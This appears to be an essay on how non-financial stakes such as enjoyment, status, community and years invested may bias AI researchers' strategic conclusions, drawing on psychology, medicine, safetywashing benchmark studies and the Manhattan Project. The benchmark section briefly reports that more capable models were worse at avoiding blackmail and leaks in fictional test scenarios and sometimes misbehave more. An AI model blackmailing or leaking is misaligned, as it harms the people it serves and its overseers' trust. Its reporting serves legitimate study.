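# Status, identity and love of the work: non-financial stakes in AI strategy conclusions

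## What a non-financial stake is and how it can shape a conclusion

People who build, study, criticise or regulate advanced artificial intelligence have to reach strategic conclusions about what to do, such as whether to build more capable models, slow down, or work inside one of the companies. Few are indifferent to the answer. Some own shares whose value depends on it, and these financial interests get most of the attention. A non-financial stake is anything other than money that a person stands to gain or lose depending on which conclusion they reach, such as a job they love, a reputation or a circle of friends. Much of the research on such stakes comes from outside AI, in psychology, which has long studied how wishes affect reasoning, and in medicine, where conflicts of interest have been debated since the 1980s.

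### The researcher without equity

A hypothetical safety researcher works at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models. She has given away all her equity and would earn the same salary at any other employer. She is deciding whether frontier work, meaning research and engineering on those models, does more harm than good, and she has no financial reason to prefer either answer. What does she still stand to lose if she concludes that it does harm?

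She would have quite a lot to lose. She would probably feel that she had to leave, and she would then lose research she enjoys, on models that outsiders cannot examine. Some of her skills, learned on her employer's systems, would lose their value. Many of her friends are colleagues, and she would in effect be telling them that they do harm. Her job also gives her standing in the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who aim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. She would no longer sit in the meetings where the company decides what to release. And she would have to think differently about the past six years. Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading AI researchers of the past three decades, described that kind of loss in a 2023 TIME profile, *Yoshua Bengio*. He said it is "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work you took to be a great thing for humanity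 "may actually be catastrophic".

Her stakes don't all favor the same conclusion. A public resignation could bring her press attention and admiration from the company's critics. If she would like those, she also has a stake in the gloomy conclusion.

Financial stakes are easier to deal with than non-financial ones, because a researcher can refuse equity. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a researcher moving from a grant-making foundation to the company that makes the Claude models promises to try to stay financially comfortable with quitting and with the equity losing value, but admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader replied by asking why anyone in that job should take equity at all. The researcher in the thought experiment has already refused it, but she still has all the other stakes on her list.

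### Suspicious convergence

Suppose an AI researcher decides that frontier work is good after all, and that the best thing someone with her skills can do for safety is the job she already has and loves. An onlooker might be bothered by what writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, call suspicious convergence. This is when what a person concludes is best matches what they already wanted more closely than chance and correlation would lead one to expect. The original example is a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his listener says she cares about human welfare instead, he answers that the opera is best for that too.

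He could be partly right. What is good for the arts is probably somewhat good for welfare, so learning that the opera excels at one should raise anybody's estimate of what it does for the other. But it would be surprising if the opera came top on both. Suppose a hundred options are scored for two aims, and the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best option for the first aim scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that aim, but only about 1.25 above the mean on the second, where about ten of the hundred options typically score higher. With a correlation of 0.9, it scores about 2.25 above the mean on the second aim, and only about one option typically scores higher.

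Chance produces this gap even when the aims don't compete. Many options are very good for the first aim without being the best for it, and one of them will usually do well on the other things that matter for the second. At the extremes, the aims often compete. Fit people tend to both run fast and throw far, but elite sprinters and throwers train for one at the expense of the other.

So the researcher's convenient conclusion deserves some suspicion, though how much depends on the details. If she had only two job offers, it is no great coincidence that one was both more fun and more useful. The same is true if fun and usefulness correlate very strongly, or if a few options are so much better than the rest that they win on almost any measure. Stronger claims also deserve more suspicion. She can modestly say that her job does some good, but she needs an argument to say that the job she would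 have picked for pleasure is also what the world most needs from her. She may have one, perhaps from inside knowledge, which an outsider can to some extent tell apart from bias. It would be a worse sign if her views changed a lot and her plans didn't change at all. Someone who comes to sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone should expect that belief to call their choice of career into question. If they keep the same career and change only their reasons for it, they probably settled on the career first and found the reasons afterwards.

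AI strategy leaves a good deal of room for wishes to shape conclusions. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychology, reports that bias seems most prevalent where information is ambiguous, and that the need to get by in the real world limits it. For example, there is no point in believing you are a great athlete if the next race will show otherwise. A forecast of what next year's models can do faces a similar test, but the claim that a careful company at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely does not, at least not soon, because the effects are years away and nobody will ever observe the world in which the company did not exist.

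People can also interpret the same act in opposite ways. A researcher who publishes a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may have made them safer, or made them easier to sell and so sped up the AI race, or both, in proportions nobody can measure. Bengio (2023), in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, asked how top researchers who are generally rational and share humanist values could disagree so strongly about the major risks. Their wishes may or may not be part of the answer, but the evidence is unclear enough that they could be.

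### Stake, bias, error and insincerity

Medicine already has terms for the AI researcher's position. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interests include patients' welfare and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students or colleagues. Most of these are legitimate, even desirable, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. The AI researcher's primary interest is getting the answer right, and everything she stands to lose is a secondary interest.

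On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. Nobody has to establish the researcher's motives, which the National Academies regard as usually impossible for outsiders and intrusive to attempt. Whether someone has a conflict also depends on the decision at hand. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who owns stock in a maker of hip prostheses. The surgeon has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip osteoarthritis but not when reviewing a manuscript on diabetic foot ulcers. Similarly, the AI researcher has a conflict when a minister asks her whether frontier training should stop, but hardly any when she referees a paper on speech recognition. This assumes that interests other than money count as conflicts, which some scholars dispute. If she learns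 of a danger under a promise of confidentiality, she faces two duties that clash, which the National Academies call a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest.

People arguing about motives tend to confuse having a stake, being biased, being wrong and being insincere. Someone who takes a job in frontier AI has a stake from the day she starts. She is biased only if the stake affects her judgement, and many people reason well despite having one. She is wrong if frontier work does harm and she thinks it doesn't. That can happen without bias, and a biased person can still be right. She is insincere if she tells the public that frontier work lowers the risk while privately believing the opposite. Calling her biased therefore doesn't mean calling her a liar, since people whose wishes have distorted their reasoning usually believe their conclusions.

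Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe an extreme case of a researcher lying to support a theory he believed. William McBride, the obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide harms unborn babies, became convinced that another drug, Debendox, also caused birth defects, and he falsified data to prove it.

Showing that the researcher is biased would give listeners less reason to rely on her judgement, but it would not refute her argument. Listeners can check a proof themselves, but if she reports that the evidence on balance favours working inside the company, they depend on which evidence she picked and how she weighed it, and should give the report somewhat less weight.

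### Motivated reasoning, step by step

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish for one answer affects which evidence a person seeks, how hard they test it and when they stop looking. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviews several decades of experiments and argues that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can build one. They don't notice that their wish influenced what went into the case, and that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

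The selection can begin with the question a person asks. In one experiment, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted. People tend to look for instances that fit the idea they are testing. Kunda suggests that a wish may affect only which question people ask, and that ordinary habits of thought then produce the conclusion, though she leaves open whether the wish also has other effects. In AI, Bengio has described a question he failed to ask. His 2023 essay recalls that for most of his career he "did not think about the dual-use nature of science", the fact that findings can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. He gives as reasons that the results seemed so far from human capabilities and that the work was only academic, "a pure pursuit of knowledge".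 Neither reason is obviously a desire, so the passage documents the omission without showing that a wish caused it.

A stake can next affect the search for evidence, much of which takes place in memory. When experimenters led people to think introversion desirable, they recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. Similarly, the AI researcher might readily recall the launch that her team's tests delayed, but need reminding of the four that went ahead. The evidence for this step is weaker than one might guess. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered information that suited their views only slightly better, with large differences between studies. People, including clinical psychologists making diagnoses, also prefer to read things that agree with them, but they sometimes seek out the other side in order to argue with it.

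The strongest evidence concerns how critically people examine what they find. Kunda describes an experiment in which women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Heavy consumers found it less convincing than light consumers did. Men, whom the claim didn't threaten, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. In another experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted their view, citing small samples or missing controls. These are legitimate criticisms, but participants applied them selectively.

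An AI researcher could do the same with two papers on whether safety research inside companies has sped up dangerous capabilities. She might go through the case selection in the paper that concludes it has, but read only the abstract of the paper that concludes it hasn't before filing it, even though both use the same method.

The last step is to stop reasoning, and a wish can affect when that happens. One theory that Kunda discusses, from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, holds that people with different wishes follow much the same train of thought but "freeze" it at different points. Suppose the researcher argues that if she left, someone less careful would fill her post. The argument is reasonable, but it should lead her to ask who the likely replacement is, how much less careful they would be, and what she would do with her time elsewhere. If she stops as soon as she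 reaches this argument, but would have kept thinking for another month had her reasoning favoured leaving, her wish has affected the outcome without making her believe anything false.

Prior knowledge limits how far wishes can shift beliefs. Extraverts who learned that introversion helps in academic life came to see themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. Kunda also concedes that the evidence for biased memory search as the mechanism is mostly indirect and that the case is "by no means ironclad".

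Wishes are also hard to separate from earlier beliefs. A researcher may reject a paper because she dislikes its conclusion, or because it contradicts much of what she already has grounds to believe. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which people said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it before judging a study of it. Both their beliefs and their support contributed to bias. Even this experiment may not fully separate beliefs from wishes, since people can believe something because they want it to be true.

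Careful thought doesn't guarantee protection either. Kunda conjectured that people who want to be right but also want a particular answer may put the extra effort into justifying that answer better, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested the idea. Some later studies link stronger scientific reasoning to less bias, while others find that able people use their ability to defend what they already thought.

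### The stakes

The stake in most of these experiments was health, politics or self-image, and none of them concerned AI strategy. It is unclear whether a love of research would be enough to trigger the same process. Hutmacher and colleagues report the suggestion that merely enjoying an activity can trigger it, as when a coffee drinker hears that coffee is bad for the heart. They also report the reply that the coffee drinker is really defending an identity as a coffee drinker. For people whose work is a large part of who they are, the two explanations predict much the same thing.

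Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues sort non-financial interests in medicine into professional (the position of one's specialty), intellectual (attachment to a theory), ideological and personal interests. For AI, sorting them by what a person would lose is more convenient. None of the resulting stakes is unique to company researchers.

| Stake | What a change of mind could cost | Who might have it outside the companies |
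|---|---|---|
| Love of the work | The daily pleasure of the research, and the models and computing power it needs | A theorist who enjoys proving theorems and thinks that safety depends on them |
| Years invested | The value of skills, papers and a public position, and the belief that the years did good | A sceptic who has long argued that language models are a dead end |
| Membership of a community | Friends, collaborators and the trust of people who hold the view | A campaigner for a pause whose friends all campaign for one |
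| Status | Recognition, invitations and citations | A critic whom journalists ring up whenever a new model appears |
| Access | A place in the room where people decide, or a hearing from those who do | An official who briefs ministers on AI risk |

The rows overlap, and most of them involve money at some point, because a reputation brings job offers and a favoured theory brings grants. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues therefore treat financial and non-financial interests as a spectrum. They open with EXCEL, a trial in which cardiologists and surgeons jointly compared stents with bypass surgery. After five years, more patients had died in the stent group, the manuscript played this down, and the chair of the surgical committee resigned. The review presents this as a case of loyalty to a specialty. But the maker of the stents had sponsored the trial, and some of the trial's authors worked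 for the company or had financial ties to it, so it is hard to say how much of the manuscript's slant came from loyalty and how much from money.

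## Love of the work and the belief that it makes AI safer

In the EXCEL trial, loyalty to a specialty was mixed up with money. Love of the work is easier to isolate, because some people accept lower pay to do work they love. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers before they accepted one. The ablest scientists tend to be offered both more pay and more scientific freedom, which can hide a tradeoff between the two, so Stern compared the offers each person received. On average, firms that let employees publish offered about 25% less, though this result depends heavily on comparing offers to the same person.

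Part of that discount may be an investment, because papers help a scientist get the next job. Not all scientists accept the discount, either. A later study, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, looked at how much extra pay individual scientists would want before they gave up publishing, and the amount varies a good deal.

Stern's test would be harder to run on frontier AI. The same few companies offer some of the most interesting research jobs and some of the best-paid ones, so people who take these jobs reveal little about whether the work or the pay attracted them. Their own accounts are more informative. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published *Reflections on OpenAI* after he left in 2025. He describes a small team that went from the first lines of code to a launch in seven weeks. It was the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, but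 he still counts joining the company among his best moves, partly because he finds it hard to imagine learning more anywhere else. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus more on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, mentions a wish "to be part of the action".

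The attractions described in these accounts include hard problems, quick results and able colleagues. Computing power is another, since a researcher at a frontier company can sometimes take just days to run an experiment that a university group could never afford.

### The argument from enjoyment

Take again the hypothetical safety researcher who has given away her equity, and suppose that she believes her work makes AI safer. A suspicious onlooker might argue like this:

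1. She enjoys frontier work.
2. Much frontier work can be described as safety work.
3. Because she enjoys the work, she accepts that description on weaker evidence than she would otherwise demand.
4. So her belief that the work makes AI safer depends on her enjoyment of it, at least in part.

Like any charge of bias, the argument could at most lower the weight of her opinion, not show that she is wrong. It is easy to grant that many people in her position enjoy the work. The argument also depends on two empirical questions, and there is some evidence on both: whether it is really so easy to label work as safety work, and whether enjoying the work makes people less demanding about using that label.

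### How easily frontier work passes for safety work

Critics and defenders of jobs at frontier companies agree that safety research overlaps with capability research, which makes models better at tasks in general. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous capabilities can give other researchers ideas for building them. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at these companies, replied that such jobs, including some outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. The organisation's article calls the distinction between the two kinds of research "extremely fuzzy" and infers that some capabilities work may reduce risk. Ellen found that inference astonishing and pointed out that staff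 at every competing company could use similar reasoning to justify moving faster.

If the boundary is that fuzzy, it gives our researcher no reason to stay or leave, but she can choose how to describe her work. Still, the pleasure of the research can't be the whole explanation for the argument, because a careers adviser who will never train a model can make it too.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of verbal dispute with measurement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models and their scores on twelve benchmarks (standard tests) of general capability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. They standardised the scores and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability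 score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they counted anything below 40% as low. Some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
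|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions; used to study how people could supervise models abler than themselves | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
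| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely track general capability. A company can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then announce the gain as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

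One of their examples shows how this can happen without anybody intending it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. The score is the sum of a term that measures miscalibration and a term that, in its simplest form, is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right. The second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure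 that keeps only the miscalibration term correlated at 20.1%. A researcher who used the Brier score could sincerely report that her new, more capable model was better calibrated when it was only more accurate.

These correlations describe benchmarks and don't show that any particular research project was useless. A safety benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters. In that case, Ren and colleagues advise working on something else, because larger models will probably fix the problem anyway. That is awkward for a researcher who enjoys the problem. If they are right, her contribution would be much smaller than the safety label suggests, though her work wouldn't be harmful.

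They also explain why so much work gets the label. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and what they call safety by association leads people to treat research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default. They offer this explanation without having measured it. Their conclusion is also convenient for them, since they specialise in measurement and recommend more of it and less alignment theory. In their favour, one of the benchmarks they found most correlated with general capabilities was ETHICS, which is largely the work of Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors.

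The models in that study are now old, but later studies have found similar entanglement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them meant to measure safety. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with each other. BBQ, a widely used bias test, contains questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Benchmarks of whether models refuse harmless requests, however, were clearly distinct from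 capability.

How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability also depends heavily on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. When they scored models on identifying both safe and unsafe records, the results correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly identified safe records, the correlation was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, which shows that small samples can mislead, and Ren and colleagues had only 26 models.

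In other studies, more capable models seem only slightly safer, or even less safe. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions when they have the means, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, a common measure of general ability. In Wang and colleagues' main group of 21 models, those that knew more tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, mentions several that found early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. The reviewers had not verified those findings themselves.

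The safety label is often easy to get, but a researcher can test it in her own case by asking whether the thing she measures would have improved anyway if her company had simply trained a larger model. If so, the label does little to justify her job. If it would have got worse, as resistance to sycophancy did in the 2024 data, she has picked a problem that scale alone won't solve, whether or not she enjoys working on it.

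### Liking a thing and judging its risks

A researcher who enjoys her work may underestimate its risks. The best-known evidence that liking distorts judgements of risk concerns the affect heuristic, in which people use their overall feeling about an activity as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. People who like an activity tend to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Unlike motivated reasoning, this doesn't require the researcher to want her work to be safe. She may judge the danger to be low just because thinking about the work feels good.

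The pattern is odd because risk and benefit are separate. If anything, they should rise together, since society has little reason to tolerate an activity with high risk and low benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that feeling connects the two in people's minds. In its first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had to answer each question within roughly five seconds, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. The average correlation between one person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 among the hurried students and −0.33 among the others, a difference that was only borderline significant. The contrast could be much larger for single items. Hurried students who saw more benefit in alcoholic drinks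 tended to see less risk in them (−0.71), while among the others the two ratings were almost unrelated (0.07).

The second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. A little over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a short text about each and rated it again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, presented as either high or low. Among students who read about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing about benefits.

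Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. The texts shifted the rating they were meant to shift in only half of the 657 cases. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The tendency is real, but a researcher who likes her work could easily be an exception.

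More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in a preregistered study of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same inverse relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. In the original experiment, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives had also failed to produce the predicted effect. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither study shows that feeling is the mechanism. Someone who reads that nuclear power is safe may simply reason, without relying on feeling, that a safe technology gets wider use and so does more good.

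Applying this to AI researchers requires some extrapolation. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers who quickly rated technologies they didn't work on. A researcher may have thought about her field for years, and the first experiment suggests that time to think weakens the effect, although the correlation was still clearly negative without time pressure. People can also enjoy working on a technology without liking it, as a chemist might love synthesizing a pesticide she hates. The argument depends on people rating a technology as safer after they come to enjoy working on it, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

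Career choices are more indirect evidence. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, summarises an argument by Paula Stephan, an economist who studies the labour market for scientists. Training takes many years, job prospects are hard to predict, and students often don't know how recent graduates have fared. Stephan argues that people enter anyway, mostly uninformed, because they love the subject. If love of a subject lets people overlook missing facts about their own job prospects, when they will be the ones harmed by a mistake, it would be a little surprising if it made them more careful about effects on everybody else.

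The same mechanism would affect people who dislike frontier work. A theorist who finds large training runs crude and boring would tend to see them as more dangerous and less useful than they are. An official who knows AI mainly through scandals probably underestimates what it could do for hospitals.

### The atomic bomb and deep learning

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Manhattan Project scientists designed the first atomic bombs, offers some evidence of what happens when people who love a project lose the reason they gave for joining it, which experiments on students can't show. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked there, described his experience in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 memoir in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had worked on the bomb because he believed that Germany might build one and that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from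 using it. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he no longer saw a justification for the work, and he left at the end of the year.

Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat asked colleagues why, and writes that the most common answer was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. By his account, scientists with such scruples were a minority, and most were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

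This is close to what the argument from enjoyment predicts. A protective purpose had brought people in, the purpose disappeared, and the interesting work went on. But the evidence is one man's recollection, forty years later, of what others told him, and he was the one who had left. The war with Japan was also a real new reason to continue, and the memoir doesn't show how many scientists would have found it convincing if the physics had been dull. The memoir does document that a good number of them gave curiosity as their reason and didn't claim to be making anyone safer.

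The most famous remark about the pleasure of weapons physics came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. In 1954 he told a government hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success. He was answering a question about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark as a scientist's creed. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the bomb, when the available designs looked unlikely to work. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked workable, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. That opposition was still among the matters held against him at the hearing.

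The context makes Oppenheimer's remark weaker evidence that pleasure in the work changed his mind. The sweet design was also feasible, and if Americans could build the weapon, the Soviet Union presumably could too. That would have given even someone who took no delight in physics a reason to reconsider. Oppenheimer also had grounds to prefer a technical explanation at the hearing, since a moral or political one would have invited more questions about his loyalty. Still, he applied the remark to the atomic bomb as well, recalling that nobody had opposed making it and that there was only some debate afterwards about its use. That fits what Rotblat heard from his colleagues.

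Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, borrowed Oppenheimer's phrase. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was working at Google then, and in May 2023 he announced that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The *New York Times* reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but no longer did. He told the newspaper that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise. He also no longer believed that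 machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

Hinton's words are better evidence of enjoyment than those of almost any other AI researcher, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the argument. He didn't claim in 2015 that his research made AI safer, and he mentioned the usual arguments only to set them aside. His case shows that love of discovery can keep someone working despite a danger he acknowledges, not that it can persuade him the danger is small. Enjoyment may have contributed to his belief that the danger was decades away, but many researchers without that stake believed the same, and he changed his mind when the models improved.

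### What enjoyment does count for

People tend to be better at work they like, because they keep at it longer and notice more. A researcher choosing between two useful safety projects can therefore reasonably favor the one she is more enthusiastic about, since she would probably do it better. But her enthusiasm isn't evidence that either project is good for the world. If frontier work does more harm than good, a gifted researcher who enjoys it does more harm than a bored one, because she gets more done.

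The need for frontier models is a better reply, and the benchmark studies partly support it. If some problems appear only in capable models, or get worse as models improve, then people have to study them in capable models. That doesn't always require a job at the company that built the model. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, ran their tests through the interfaces that companies sell to developers. Their main panel consisted of models released in 2024 and 2025, though, and this access would not have let them change how a closed model was trained or examine an unreleased one. A researcher whose project requires either has a real reason to work at the company. One whose project would run just as well on a model that anybody can rent needs a different reason, and the honest one might be that they like working there.

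Some people who plainly loved the work, including Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio, turned against it, or at least against its direction, and Bengio found the change of mind painful. This counts against a strong version of the argument, since enjoyment evidently doesn't settle what a person concludes. These cases don't show how often enjoyment outweighs doubt, because people who changed their minds get interviewed and people who quietly dropped their doubts don't. Some of them also had less to give up than our researcher would. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and Bengio continued doing research by redirecting it towards safety. Rotblat gave up more, since he left the most exciting physics project in the world before anyone knew whether it would work, though he stayed in physics and later applied nuclear physics to medicine.

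## Years invested in a career, a method or a public position

Rotblat had spent less than a year at Los Alamos when he left, and his knowledge of physics was as valuable afterwards as before. Someone who has worked on one approach to AI for fifteen years, and publicly called it the right one, would give up much more by changing course. If she stays, onlookers may wrongly suspect her of the sunk cost error, which is counting what one has already spent as a reason to go on. Her skills may be more valuable where she is than anywhere else, which is a sound reason to stay. Or she may dread taking back what she said in public. Losing face would be a real loss to her, but it has no bearing on whether the approach works.

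### A worked example

Suppose the hypothetical safety researcher has spent her six years on one method for inspecting models and is considering a move to computer security. If she stays, she would do 10 units of good over the rest of her career. In security she would do 12, but she would lose 3 while retraining, which leaves 9. She should stay, even though security is the more valuable field, because she has already trained for the other one. She should move only if security is worth more than 13 before subtracting the loss from retraining.

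Neither sum includes the six years. Suppose we count them as a loss of 20. When security is worth 12, staying then comes to −10 and moving to −11. When it is worth 14, staying comes to −10 and moving to −9. The better option in each case is the same as before, because nothing she does now will bring the years back and the loss therefore applies equally to both options.

The years can still matter through what they produced. Staying is worth as much as 10 because of her skills. Her results matter too, and if the method has disappointed for six years, she should probably lower the 10. A long effort with little to show for it is therefore some reason to leave, but people who make the sunk cost error treat it as a reason to stay.

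Suppose she has also been telling audiences for years that the method will work. Taking that back might make her feel foolish and lose her invitations, and she may care enough about this to stay even when security is worth 14. That isn't a sunk cost error, because she can still avoid the embarrassment. But the harm would be to her and not to the world, except insofar as a damaged reputation would make her less useful. If a minister asks her whether the method deserves public money, she should give her embarrassment no weight in her answer.

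An outsider can rarely tell which of these considerations keeps her working on the method. She can make some progress herself by imagining that she had all her present skills without having spent any time acquiring them, and had never said anything about the method in public. If she would still choose it, her reason for staying is probably sound. This is a fairer test than asking whether she would advise a student to start on the method today, because the student would still need the training she already has.

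### Sunk money and sunk time

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, arranged for the ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre to charge the first 60 buyers of season tickets the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, at random. The experimenters dropped six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price should have made no difference. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. That difference is less than one ticket per person, and it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

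Another of their experiments is more relevant to strategic conclusions because it measured what people believed as well as what they would do. Students imagined running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. If the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish it. If the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 would spend the same amount. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those whose imagined company had already spent money on it gave an average of 41 out of 100, and the others gave 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism encouraged people to continue or resulted from the decision to continue.

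Later research mostly supports the sunk-cost effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled 100 results in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, or 0.44 for decisions about whether to continue a project. The effect faded with time after a ticket or other purchase, but in projects it was largest after long delays, perhaps because people also count the elapsed time as an investment. Training in economics made no reliable difference. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, though, and some that observed behaviour found no effect. Households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more, and most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on reaching an island.

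That meta-analysis covers only money, but what people invest in a career is mainly time. Soman's 2001 experiments suggested that people care less about sunk time than about sunk money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated them with 821 Americans online in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. In a scenario about choosing between projects, Soman found almost no effect of time already spent (0.02, where 0 means none). The replication found a clear effect (0.32), at least as large as that of money (0.23). In a scenario about theatre and concert tickets, sunk money again affected choices more than sunk time.

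People sometimes treat the time they have already spent as a reason to continue. It is hard to say whether this effect is stronger or weaker when they have invested a whole working life, because researchers can't randomly assign people to fifteen-year careers.

### Researchers who test their own therapies

Psychotherapy trials are a closer parallel to an AI researcher evaluating her own method. Many of the researchers who run them favour one of the therapies being tested, and some invented it. Psychologists call this preference researcher allegiance and have measured how strongly it correlates with the results.

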